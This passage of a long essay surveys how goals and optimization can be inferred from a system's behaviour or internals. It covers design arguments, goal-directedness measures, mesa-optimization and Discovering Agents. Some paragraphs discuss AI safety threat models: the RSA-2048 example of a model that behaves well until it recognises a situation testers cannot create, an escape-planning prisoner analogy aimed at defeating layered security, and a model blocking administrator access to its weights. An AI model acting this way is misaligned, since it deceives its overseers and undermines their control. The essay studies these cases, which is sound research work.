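This is why Sober is willing to infer design from a mousetrap or from Mount Rushmore. The biochemist Michael Behe, who argues that the cell's more intricate machinery must have had a designer, says that both inferences rest on the same principles as his own. Sober disagrees, because we already know that people like to make things such as mousetraps and are able to make them. To find how probable a bacterial flagellum would be if it were designed, we would have to average over all possible designers, and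 nobody knows how to do this.

Lutz argues on purely logical grounds that the bare claim that there was a designer does not change the probability of any observation, because for any designer who would probably have produced some feature, we can consistently describe another who probably would not have. Some defenders of design have tried to infer the designer's aims from the designed things, but Lutz replies that they assume a designer who makes decisions much as people do. He thinks intelligent design could become testable if its supporters committed to a designer with specific intentions.

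Some critics of Sober's condition also reject intelligent design. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) argues that the condition is too strict, because it would also rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. The paper holds that the biological design argument is testable and fails because it conflicts with the evidence. The archaeologist with a tool of unknown purpose seems to support the critics, since she infers a maker without knowing what that maker wanted. However, she knows a lot about people in general, including what their hands can do and that they shape stones for many purposes. Independent evidence about the kind of designer seems to be enough, even without any about the particular one.

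On that reading, goal hypotheses about trained models are much easier to test than design hypotheses about eyes. Researchers know what the training rewarded, and they can test separately what a model is able to do. They can use the reward to propose candidate goals before looking at the behaviour in question. The reward isn't enough to settle which goal is right, since Brown and Young's maze agents were still drawn to features of a goal from an earlier stage of training. But the hypothesis that a model goes for red objects because training once rewarded that makes definite predictions, while the hypothesis that it has some goal makes none, for the reason Lutz gives.

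### Dembski's reply

Dembski answered in *Another Way to Detect Design?*, an essay on the website Metanexus. His main objection is that people who compare likelihoods use his notion of specification without saying so. When we notice a pattern in an event, he argues, we compare the probabilities, under chance and design, of a larger event made up of all the outcomes that show the pattern, rather than of that exact event. He thinks we need an account of specification to pick out this larger event.

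This is wrong for the green balls. "Seven green out of ten" is a larger event of the kind he means, covering 120 different orders, but we could just as well use the exact order in which the balls came out. The factor of 120 then drops out of both probabilities, and their ratio is still 7.5 million to one. Nobody needs to choose a pattern when each hypothesis assigns a probability to every exact outcome.

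Dembski is closer to the truth about hypotheses that people make up after seeing the result, like Yudkowsky's mind that wanted exactly this string. Such a hypothesis always makes the result more probable than chance does, so a comparison needs some way to discount it. Sober's demand for independent evidence would do this, as would Dembski's φ. A third way is to divide the prior probability among all the goals that someone might have had, so that each additional goal leaves less for the rest. A comparison therefore needs something that serves the purpose of specification, though not necessarily Dembski's version.

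Dembski's next example is harder to dismiss. One urn has five white balls and five black, and another has seven white and three black. Someone has drawn a ball from one of them a thousand times, returning it each time, and every ball was white. The probability of this is about 1 in 10^301 for the first urn and 1 in 10^155 for the second, so the likelihood ratio favours the second urn by a factor of about 10^146. Dembski says the only sensible conclusion is that nobody sampled either urn at random, and that choosing between them is like choosing between a moon made of cheese and one made of nylon.

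The ratio between the two urn hypotheses is still correct, but both hypotheses are bad. Suppose we add a third, that someone picked white balls on purpose, and give it a prior probability of only 1 in 10^100. It makes the result certain, so it still comes out ahead of the second urn by a factor of about 10^55. Comparing hypotheses works here once the right rival is on the list. The ratio doesn't show when a rival is missing, but a very low probability under every hypothesis is a useful sign of it. People who measure goals in trained models should look at how well each hypothesis fits the data on its own, as well as at the ratio.

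Dembski also complains that Sober's likelihoods are often "probabilities in name only". Sober compares design, random physical processes and natural selection as explanations of well-adapted organisms, and says that one explanation makes such organisms much more probable than another, but gives no numbers. The complaint is fair for the history of life, and it applies at least as much to Dembski's own probability for the flagellum.

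Finally, Dembski argues that designers invent things, so that we "cannot predict what an inventor would do short of becoming that inventor". He mentions *Gadsby*, Ernest Vincent Wright's 1939 novel of more than 50,000 words, none of which contains the letter *e*. Presumably nobody predicted it. But about 13% of the letters in English text are *e*, so if letters were independent, even a thousand in a row without one would occur by chance only about once in 10^60 tries. If the author was avoiding *e*, its absence is certain, and there are only 26 letters to avoid. We can therefore infer design by comparing the hypotheses, even though we didn't foresee it, as long as the aim is easy to state and we know that human authors sometimes set themselves such tasks. If we couldn't state the aim even afterwards, we couldn't make the comparison, but presumably Dembski's test would fail too, because it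 needs a pattern that someone can describe.

### Goal-seekers against rules

With a trained agent, an observer can supply the numbers that Dembski found missing by writing down a goal, adding an assumption about how reliably the agent pursues it, and calculating the probability of each action. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) used this method to turn a distinction of Dennett's into a calculation. Dennett described two ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance we work from its mechanism, and in the intentional stance we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Physics is the better choice for a falling stone, because saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

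Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if they describe it by a goal that it pursues. An observer rarely knows which rule or which goal to test, so they take a weighted average over many of each. Let *x* be the inputs the system received and *y* the actions it took. Then:

Device(y|x) = sum over rules d of w(d) · P(y|x, d)

Agent(y|x) = sum over goals g of w(g) · P(y|x, g)

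P(agent|x, y) = Agent(y|x) / [Device(y|x) + Agent(y|x)]

The weights *w* are prior probabilities that sum to one within each class. The last line is Bayes' theorem with equal prior probabilities for agents and devices. In a class with many members, the weights are small on average, which discounts any hypothesis that fits only because there were so many to choose from.

In the most general version of the method, the rules are all possible computer programs, and a program of *k* bits gets a weight of 2^−*k*, so shorter programs count more, as in Kolmogorov complexity. But a program can contain a planner, so a device can imitate any agent with only a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes slow programs, which would give such imitations less weight. This penalty doesn't apply to an agent's planning, however, so almost everything may then look like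 an agent. To compensate, they suggest squaring the penalty on complicated goals.

The experiments used a much simpler setting. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a small maze that contains four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on which of six kinds of cell is in front of it and which way it last moved. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4^24 fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. An agent takes a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε in order to include agents that often make mistakes.

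Each result is a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a class assigned to the path. Lower is better, and each nat of difference between two classes multiplies the odds in favor of the class with the lower loss by about 2.7.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
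| Reaching a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

We can see roughly where these numbers come from. The device class starts with no information about what the triangle will do in each situation, so its predictions depend on the moves observed so far. If the triangle makes the same move all *n* times it is in a situation, the class gives those moves a probability of 6/[(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)]. For six occasions this is 1 in 84, a loss of 4.4 nats. On a loop that uses four situations about six times each, the class would therefore lose about 18 nats, which is close to the measured loss for circling. The agent class loses at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, because the goal balloon is not specified in advance. It also loses ln(T+1) over a path of *T* steps without a mistake, and ln 2 whenever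 two moves are equally good. These losses are small if the triangle is heading for a balloon.

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to one. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it favours an agent by about 98,000 to one because evidence accumulated over more steps. For wall-following, the posterior Orseau and colleagues report implies a gap of about 17 nats, whereas their losses differ by 25, but either gap is decisive.

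### Predicting better than a coin

MacDermott and colleagues compare the hypothesis that a system has a goal with only one alternative, that it chooses uniformly at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a goal predicts the system's behavior than random choice does.

They need to know what a goal predicts when the system pursues it imperfectly. If they assumed perfect pursuit, a single wrong turn would have a probability of zero and would refute the hypothesis that the system has the goal. So for each average utility that a policy could earn, they take the most random policy that earns it. They measure randomness by entropy, which gives the method its name. This choice assumes that the system achieves a certain level of success and nothing more about how it behaves.

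For a single decision, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). The number β stands for how reliably the system picks the better option. At zero it picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. The measure is then

goal-directedness = the maximum, over β, of the average of [ln P(action|β) − ln(1/number of actions)]

where the average is over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

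In the mouse example, where the utilities are +1 and −1, the model predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). Suppose it does so 80% of the time.

1. The best prediction of an 80% tendency is 80%. Setting the expression equal to 0.8 gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2.
2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
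3. Under the coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits.

If a mouse always goes to the cheese, β can grow without limit. The model then predicts every move with certainty, so its average log-probability is zero and the score is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. The 80% mouse scores little on one choice, but the evidence adds up over many. If it goes the right way 80 times out of 100, the data favor the goal hypothesis over the coin-toss hypothesis by about 19 nats, or more than 200 million to one.

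A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The definition allows β to be negative, which makes worse options more likely, and a very large negative β predicts this mouse's behaviour perfectly. Always missing the cheese is as hard to do by accident as always finding it, so the score correctly reflects that the cheese affects where the mouse goes, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random, though they leave it out for simplicity. Anyone using the measure to look for harmful goals would need the sign, since a model that carefully avoids causing some harm could otherwise score as high as one that tries to cause it.

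The measure gives the same score if someone doubles the utilities or adds a constant to them, and it gives zero if the system has no influence on the outcome. The score is also lower for easy goals, just as hitting a large target is weaker evidence that Dembski's archer was aiming. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 nats with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats with two, three and four.

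Often the observer doesn't know the goal, so MacDermott and colleagues search through many utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. In the same test, this search gave scores between 32 and 35 nats however large the goal region was. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its path better. The narrower goal is a reasonable summary of the behaviour, but anyone who took it for the agent's real objective would be wrong about the reward.

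The search also can't reliably tell ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the outcome, provided we allow any utility function over each. They see this as an advantage, because an observer can look for long-term goals without waiting for the outcomes.

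### Which rivals get in

Both measures can compare only the hypotheses they are given. If a mouse reaches the cheese in 20 runs out of 20, ten with the cheese on the left and ten with it on the right, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0.69 nats per run, or about a million to one in total in favour of a goal over a coin toss. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the same runs have a probability of 1/21 if the mouse has the goal, and 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121, if it follows a simple reflex such as "turn to the side the smell comes from". The goal is now favoured by less than six to one, because simple reflexes explain the runs far better than a coin toss does.

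Having a richer set of rival hypotheses does not remove the problem. In another of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. When agents had to keep one goal throughout, their loss was 92.14, against 64.49 for devices, so the path looked like the work of a device. When agents could occasionally change goals, their loss fell to 30.30, which was overwhelming evidence for an agent. It seems right to allow such changes, since people change their minds in the middle of a journey. But the result also means that someone who tests a model only for fixed goals can find strong evidence that it has no goals.

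A similar doubt applies to the wall-following triangle. Orseau and colleagues remark that it is tempting to say it "wants to avoid walls", but that this seems less apt once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but the experiment didn't test for wall avoidance, because the only goals on the list were balloons. The agent loss of 45.55 shows only that the triangle wasn't seeking a balloon.

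Neither class fits the random walk. A policy that picks one of four moves at random has a loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, lower than both figures in the table. Given the same prior probability as the other two, it would have a posterior probability of about 95%. Without it, the calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. This is Dembski's problem of the thousand white balls on a smaller scale. For circling, the agent class also did worse than random choice would have done (37.48 against 34.7). A researcher who used both measures would catch these cases, because one includes the random policy that the other lacks.

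The comparison also depends on how a hypothesis treats mistakes. In CliffWorld, a policy that acted at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 nats for the environment's own reward, but 26.1 when MacDermott and colleagues searched for the utility function that best predicted it. The gap probably arises because serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones under their model, whereas this policy was as likely to act at random near the cliff as anywhere else. A network with an unusual pattern of errors could therefore pursue exactly the goal we have in mind and still score low for it.

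The observer also has to choose which outcomes a goal could be about. If we allow goals about the system's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, since we can say that it wanted to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. If we leave out the outcome that the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. They advise treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment and may be impractical for large systems.

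Both measures omit another rival, which may be the most important one for trained models. This is Dennett's design stance, a third way of predicting behaviour, in which we rely on what someone made a thing to do. We expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring then because that is what alarm clocks are for, without studying its gears or supposing that it wants us to wake up. Orseau and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore this stance.

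That omission may do little harm for a stone or an animal in the wild, but it matters more for a trained network, because "it does what training rewarded" often predicts the network's behaviour very well. Suppose developers train a network to reach the magenta balloon, and it goes straight there. In mazes like the ones it trained on, the design stance predicts this path just as well as the goal does, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to one. The 940 to one ratio in favour of an agent came from comparing a goal with simple reflexes, so it doesn't help us choose between the goal and the design stance. To tell the two apart, someone would have to put the network in a maze where seeking the balloon and repeating what training rewarded lead to different moves, and state beforehand which move each hypothesis predicts.

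## Looking inside: optimization as a fact about mechanism

A new maze can distinguish between two hypotheses about a network only if someone thinks to build it. Hubinger and colleagues would instead inspect the algorithm the network runs. The argument for this starts with objects that score well on outcomes but clearly don't optimize anything.

### The bottle cap and the liver

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argues against definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved more fully than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were scrambled at random. He counts Yudkowsky's definition among these, and returned to the topic in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*.

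His best-known example is the bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues took up. A cap that is screwed on keeps water in the bottle. If we remove the cap, drill a hole in it or leave it loose, the water will probably evaporate or spill. If only one in a million randomly shaped pieces of plastic would keep the water in, the cap beats that baseline by about 20 bits, even though it is just a rigid object that somebody designed.

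Filan didn't find this example very compelling. Yudkowsky would not call the cap an optimizer, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description, just as "it always comes up heads" is for a coin. But Filan was uneasy about this argument, because he thinks a program that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that anyone with the source code could predict, should still count as an optimizer.

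Filan therefore added the example of his liver, which has no simple description. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the counterfactual definition, the liver is an excellent optimizer of his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver clears waste from the blood, makes proteins and helps with digestion. It is connected to his income because evolution favoured bodies that survive and reproduce, and people with such bodies can also earn money.

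One reader replied that the cap and the liver are both products of real optimizers, so a high score at least shows that an optimizer was involved somewhere in the object's history. Filan agreed that this was important but thought it still gave the wrong answer for the liver, since natural selection was never optimizing anyone's income. The reply also doesn't help much with a trained network, because we already know that training produced it.

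### Optimizers that make no difference

Filan later noticed that these definitions also fail in the other direction. He borrowed the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility. In a typical Frankfurt case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible.

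In Filan's version, he plays Go by imagining what would happen after various moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing very badly. If Filan would win 70% of the time and Shin 99%, removing Filan would raise his side's chances of winning by 29 percentage points. By the counterfactual definition, he is therefore optimizing to lose, although he is trying hard to win.

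MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness seems to have a similar problem. In a causal model that includes Shin, bad moves lead to a win more often than good ones, so Filan would look like the mouse that runs away from the cheese. If the model leaves Shin out, Filan appears to want to win. The right model is the one that matches Filan's beliefs.

A commenter on Filan's post defended the outcome-based approach, arguing that someone who cared only about his side winning should have let Shin play, so Filan is either making a mistake or pursuing a different goal, such as winning by himself. But the commenter admitted that this approach doesn't deal well with mistaken beliefs. Suppose someone has spent her life in a room with one button, and has overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. The outcome-based approach would conclude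 that she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to assume some standard set of beliefs for everyone or find out what she believes, and finding out what she believes requires more than scoring outcomes.

### The definition of a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches among options and scores them with an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". The term mesa-optimizer is still in use, for example in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which points out that training a model only to predict the next word could produce one.

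The bottle cap and the liver are not optimizers because they don't search for anything. Filan is an optimizer when he plays Go, at least while he is comparing moves, regardless of who is standing behind him.

Hubinger and colleagues call the objective used in the internal search the mesa-objective. They distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. In an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger illustrated the difference with OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It looked as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it had many heuristics and not much search, and that training had kept those heuristics because they won games.

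He also explained why he wanted a definition based on mechanism. Suppose we train a model on small mazes that each have a green arrow at the exit, then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may go to the exit, go to the arrow or get lost. A model that seeks exits and one that seeks arrows behave identically throughout training, so the rewards can't favour one over the other. Which one we get depends on the training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to produce some internal arrangements over others that perform equally well. It may, for example, favour simpler ones. To estimate how often training will produce an optimizer, we therefore need to know what an optimizer looks like inside.

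Filan objected that training mostly selects for behaviour and that people understand very little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points. The maze example also doesn't show that behaviour is useless as evidence, because testing the two models on larger mazes easily separates them.

A better argument for looking inside is that some models might behave differently only in situations that testers can't create. Hubinger's example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, involves RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody at the time could find its two prime factors. A model with a goal of its own could behave well until it saw the factors, reasoning that its trainers could not have computed them. Testers would need the factors to trigger the bad behaviour, but the model could check them just by multiplying. The example is deliberately far-fetched,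 but recognizing a situation is generally easier than faking one.

Looking inside a program can also mislead. Filan described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which finds the minimum because of a programming mistake. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who could read the names and not the code would conclude that it was searching for the longest. Hubinger accepted the point and said that tools for inspecting a model have to show what its parts do. This is hard for a neural network, whose parts don't even have names.

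### Too narrow or too broad?

Humans are the most awkward case for the definition. Hubinger and colleagues used them as an example of mesa-optimizers, but Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that humans clearly don't qualify. In his view, people usually consider three or four alternatives at most, after heuristics have done most of the narrowing. He also doubts that the brain compares them against any explicit objective function.

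Barnett's other example is a small network in a maze of chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn the reward. The network might follow the wall until it detects a key and then move towards it. It would not be comparing moves and preferring those that bring more keys, though an observer would probably think it was. It could keep collecting keys even after they became useless. Orseau and colleagues give a more impressive example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without its usual tree search. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

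One commenter raised a human example, suggesting to Barnett that the September 11 attackers had searched through possible plans for one that served their aims. Barnett allowed that terrorist organizations may deliberate in this way but said he meant ordinary activities, such as walking around or looking for food. Another commenter replied with the example of a prisoner who reads, exercises and chats for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. He is like an inmate who has no plans but would walk out through an open door in most respects, but for the prison's architect he is much more like someone who thinks only about escape. If five layers of security each work 90% of the time and fail independently, they will hold the inmate without plans with a probability of 99.999%. The prisoner working on his escape will try to make all five fail at once.

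Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that humans are mesa-optimizers but "relatively non-central" ones. He said it would be very inefficient to search before every movement, but people may use planning to revise the heuristics they follow the rest of the time. This seems the right answer to Barnett's point about how rarely people search, though it doesn't settle whether they have an explicit objective.

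The more serious complaint is that a model may be dangerous without searching at all. A co-author of the original paper replied to Barnett that he was happy to drop the claim about search, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that training used to select it. Another commenter recommended worrying mainly about models that we can sensibly describe as having the wrong goal, whether or not they search explicitly. When someone asked Barnett for a realistic case of such danger without a mesa-optimizer, he had no detailed example. He argued instead that humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers, which will persuade only people who already accept his view of humans. But he was right that if a network has no explicit objective, researchers who look for one will find nothing, and that this won't show the network's behaviour is safe.

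The definition may also be too broad. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a later post from a training programme for alignment researchers, points out that sparse linear regression arguably qualifies. This routine statistical method looks for a formula that has few variables and fits the data well, so it does search for something that scores well on an objective. An attention layer, a standard component of language models, might also qualify, because it scans many inputs and gives more weight to some of them. Nobody worries about regression solvers, and the post suggests that the ability to make long-term plans is what matters.

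The post compares what we should expect inside networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. She has no time to work through possible continuations, so she relies on heuristics, but she formed many of them during years of working through continuations. The post predicts that networks will mostly contain similar mixtures of heuristics and search, with more of the search-like parts as models improve and no clear point at which optimization begins. If so, the question "is it a mesa-optimizer?" may often have no yes-or-no answer. Hubinger and colleagues had conceded some of this in 2019, when they wrote that there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer" and that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

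### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. This definition requires no internal search but still excludes the bottle cap.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It keeps a current estimate *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If the estimate is 1, the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004. After many steps it reaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such an interruption. The program recovers only from some values, although Flint writes as if any value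 would do. From −1 it goes to −1.414, and above about 22 each step overshoots by more than the last.

The bottle cap fails because the basin and the target are the same set of states, those with the water inside the bottle. If a water molecule gets out, nothing tends to bring it back. Billiard balls also fail, since nudging one changes where they all end up. A tree passes because it keeps growing after losing a branch. So does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, though only weakly. If we add a robot built to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also overcome barriers. Flint treats this as a matter of degree and would say that the system with the robot optimizes more robustly.

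Flint's answer about the liver is less satisfying. Filan and the economy together form an optimizing system, because Filan will get around many obstacles to making money. But Flint thinks we can't generally ask which part is doing the optimizing, any more than we can ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. That may be true of trees, but with a trained network it sets aside our original question of whether the optimizing happens in the network or happened earlier, in training.

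Flint's concept of retargetability could help. We can give the robot a new goal by changing a few cells of its memory, and it will then push the ball just as reliably to another place. No tiny change to a valley will redirect the ball like this. If researchers could redirect a network's behaviour with a small internal change, without making it less competent, that would be good evidence that it stores something like a goal.

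### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it does not meet this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

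They test the idea on a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slides the opposite way the other 25%. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. They then change the environment, give the mouse enough trials to notice, and see what it does.

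| Situation | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both changes | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that always goes right looks the same as a cheese-seeker in the original situation, but it won't switch in the second and third rows. Filan's liver would also fail a test like this, because it would keep removing ammonia from his blood even if an employer started paying him to have it there.

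Further interventions distinguish ends from means, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't reliably do. Suppose we give the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. We can also make its choices have no effect. If the mouse still chooses differently when we move the cheese, it isn't doing so for the sake of the consequences.

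An ordinary thermostat fails the test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. After training, the network's policy is frozen and generally won't adapt, so they consider the training process to be the agent, not the network.

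That conclusion seems too quick for networks that can adapt without changing their weights. A network that can see the cheese may follow it to the other side, and a language model may cope when someone tells it that two controls have been swapped. Whether this counts as a new policy or as the old policy responding to new information depends on how the modeller describes the system. Passing the test also wouldn't show that the network searches. If training included both icy and dry floors, the network may have learned a separate rule for each.

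The method requires a modeller to divide the variables into two kinds: ordinary events, such as where the mouse goes, and mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that someone has to do this labelling by hand, and that the result is only yes or no. A mouse that adapts slightly and one that adapts perfectly get the same verdict. The proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, which real mice and networks don't do. A commenter on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* doubts that there is a clear boundary between the two kinds of variable, since people can change their whole policy after a single event.

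*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that many systems count as adaptive relative to one reference class but not another. Kenton and colleagues accept something similar about their own method. If the modeller leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the method picks out that variable's nearest causes instead. Someone who recorded the mouse's position but left out the cheese would conclude that the mouse cared about position for its own sake.

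## Goals as descriptions: what the observer brings

Kenton and colleagues' verdict on the mouse depends on which variables the modeller records. This is what Dennett's view would lead us to expect. He held that a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps us predict its behaviour, so an observer has to supply the description and choose which behaviour to predict. This leaves open how much of the result comes from the system and how much from the observer.

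### The thermostat and the Martians

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. Realists think it is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at, while interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett accepted part of each view. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but adds that we can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works.

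The thermostat is the standard test case. When one closes a switch at noon, we can say that it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. We can also say that the cold moved a part, which closed the switch. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses what he calls the unity condition to decide when it is useful to explain behaviour by wants. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. "It wants food" groups them together and lets us predict new ones. A single mechanical explanation already covers everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds very little. To apply the condition to a trained network, we would check whether the behaviours that serve the supposed goal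 have anything in common besides serving it.

Dennett also argued that Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without mentioning beliefs, would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that we can describe only from the intentional stance. He was answering the objection that, if the Martians never needed to mention our beliefs, we might seem to have them only in the view of less clever observers. The passage appears on a Lancaster University course page called *The intentional stance*.

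Patterns are easy to invent. Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, gives the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of a sphere defined by all the socks he has ever lost. It has a definite location and no conceivable use. He uses compressibility to separate real patterns from bogus ones. A real pattern lets us describe the data in fewer bits than it would take to list them. Millhouse, in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), argues that the way data scientists work complicates this test. Compressibility is still the most common answer to the worry that observers can find whatever goals they like.

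### Missing cheese, black holes and hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They argue for this mostly by altering MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

If we take the cheese out of the maze, the mouse may still be looking for it, but nothing it does affects whether it gets any, so a determined search scores the same as a random walk. If we instead replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole can do no better than one that doesn't care.

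I don't think these cases do much damage.

MacDermott and colleagues treat a score as evidence. The score is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome, which is right for both mice. We can put some cheese back to find out whether the wandering mouse wants it. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measure may still work in the black hole case, but reasonably say that this depends on how we formalize the situation. If the model records when the mouse arrives as well as whether it does, the score can rise above zero, because one direction may be quicker.

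Their problem of granularity is harder. Suppose the mouse has reached the cheese in 20 runs out of 20. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each run satisfied all three goals, so they explain the mouse's moves equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard add more possibilities, such as wanting the cheese now or later, and wanting all of it or just its protein.

We could test many of these questions by experiment. We could swap the piece for another, or feed the mouse beforehand and see whether it still makes the effort. But each experiment settles one distinction, and we can always draw a finer one. How much this matters depends on why we are asking. Rajcic and Søgaard's example from AI safety is a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. An operator who sees this has reason to act before settling exactly which kinds of access the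 model would block.

A second mouse causes a different difficulty. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one walks away, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. A model that leaves out the rival would classify a bluff as avoidance. Including the rival requires modelling what each mouse believes about the other, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this calculation soon becomes intractable.

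They don't expect looking inside a network to settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, but it did no better than chance. They suggest that networks do not encode goals directly and can realize the same goal in many ways. This is weak evidence, since sorting points into two groups hardly counts as a goal, and they admit that the classifier's limits may explain the failure. Bush and colleagues had more success with their Sokoban agent because they examined its activity while it played.

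Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system. A mouse might reliably find cheese while representing only "something yellow". Someone who perfectly decoded its internal goal would find only "something yellow" and would have to know about the mouse's surroundings to describe it as seeking cheese. They still accept measures of goal-directedness as useful tools, provided researchers state the assumptions behind them.

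### Choosing a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the point from goals to agency in general. It starts from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. An observer has to make a choice before judging each of these conditions, and the paper calls these four choices a reference frame.

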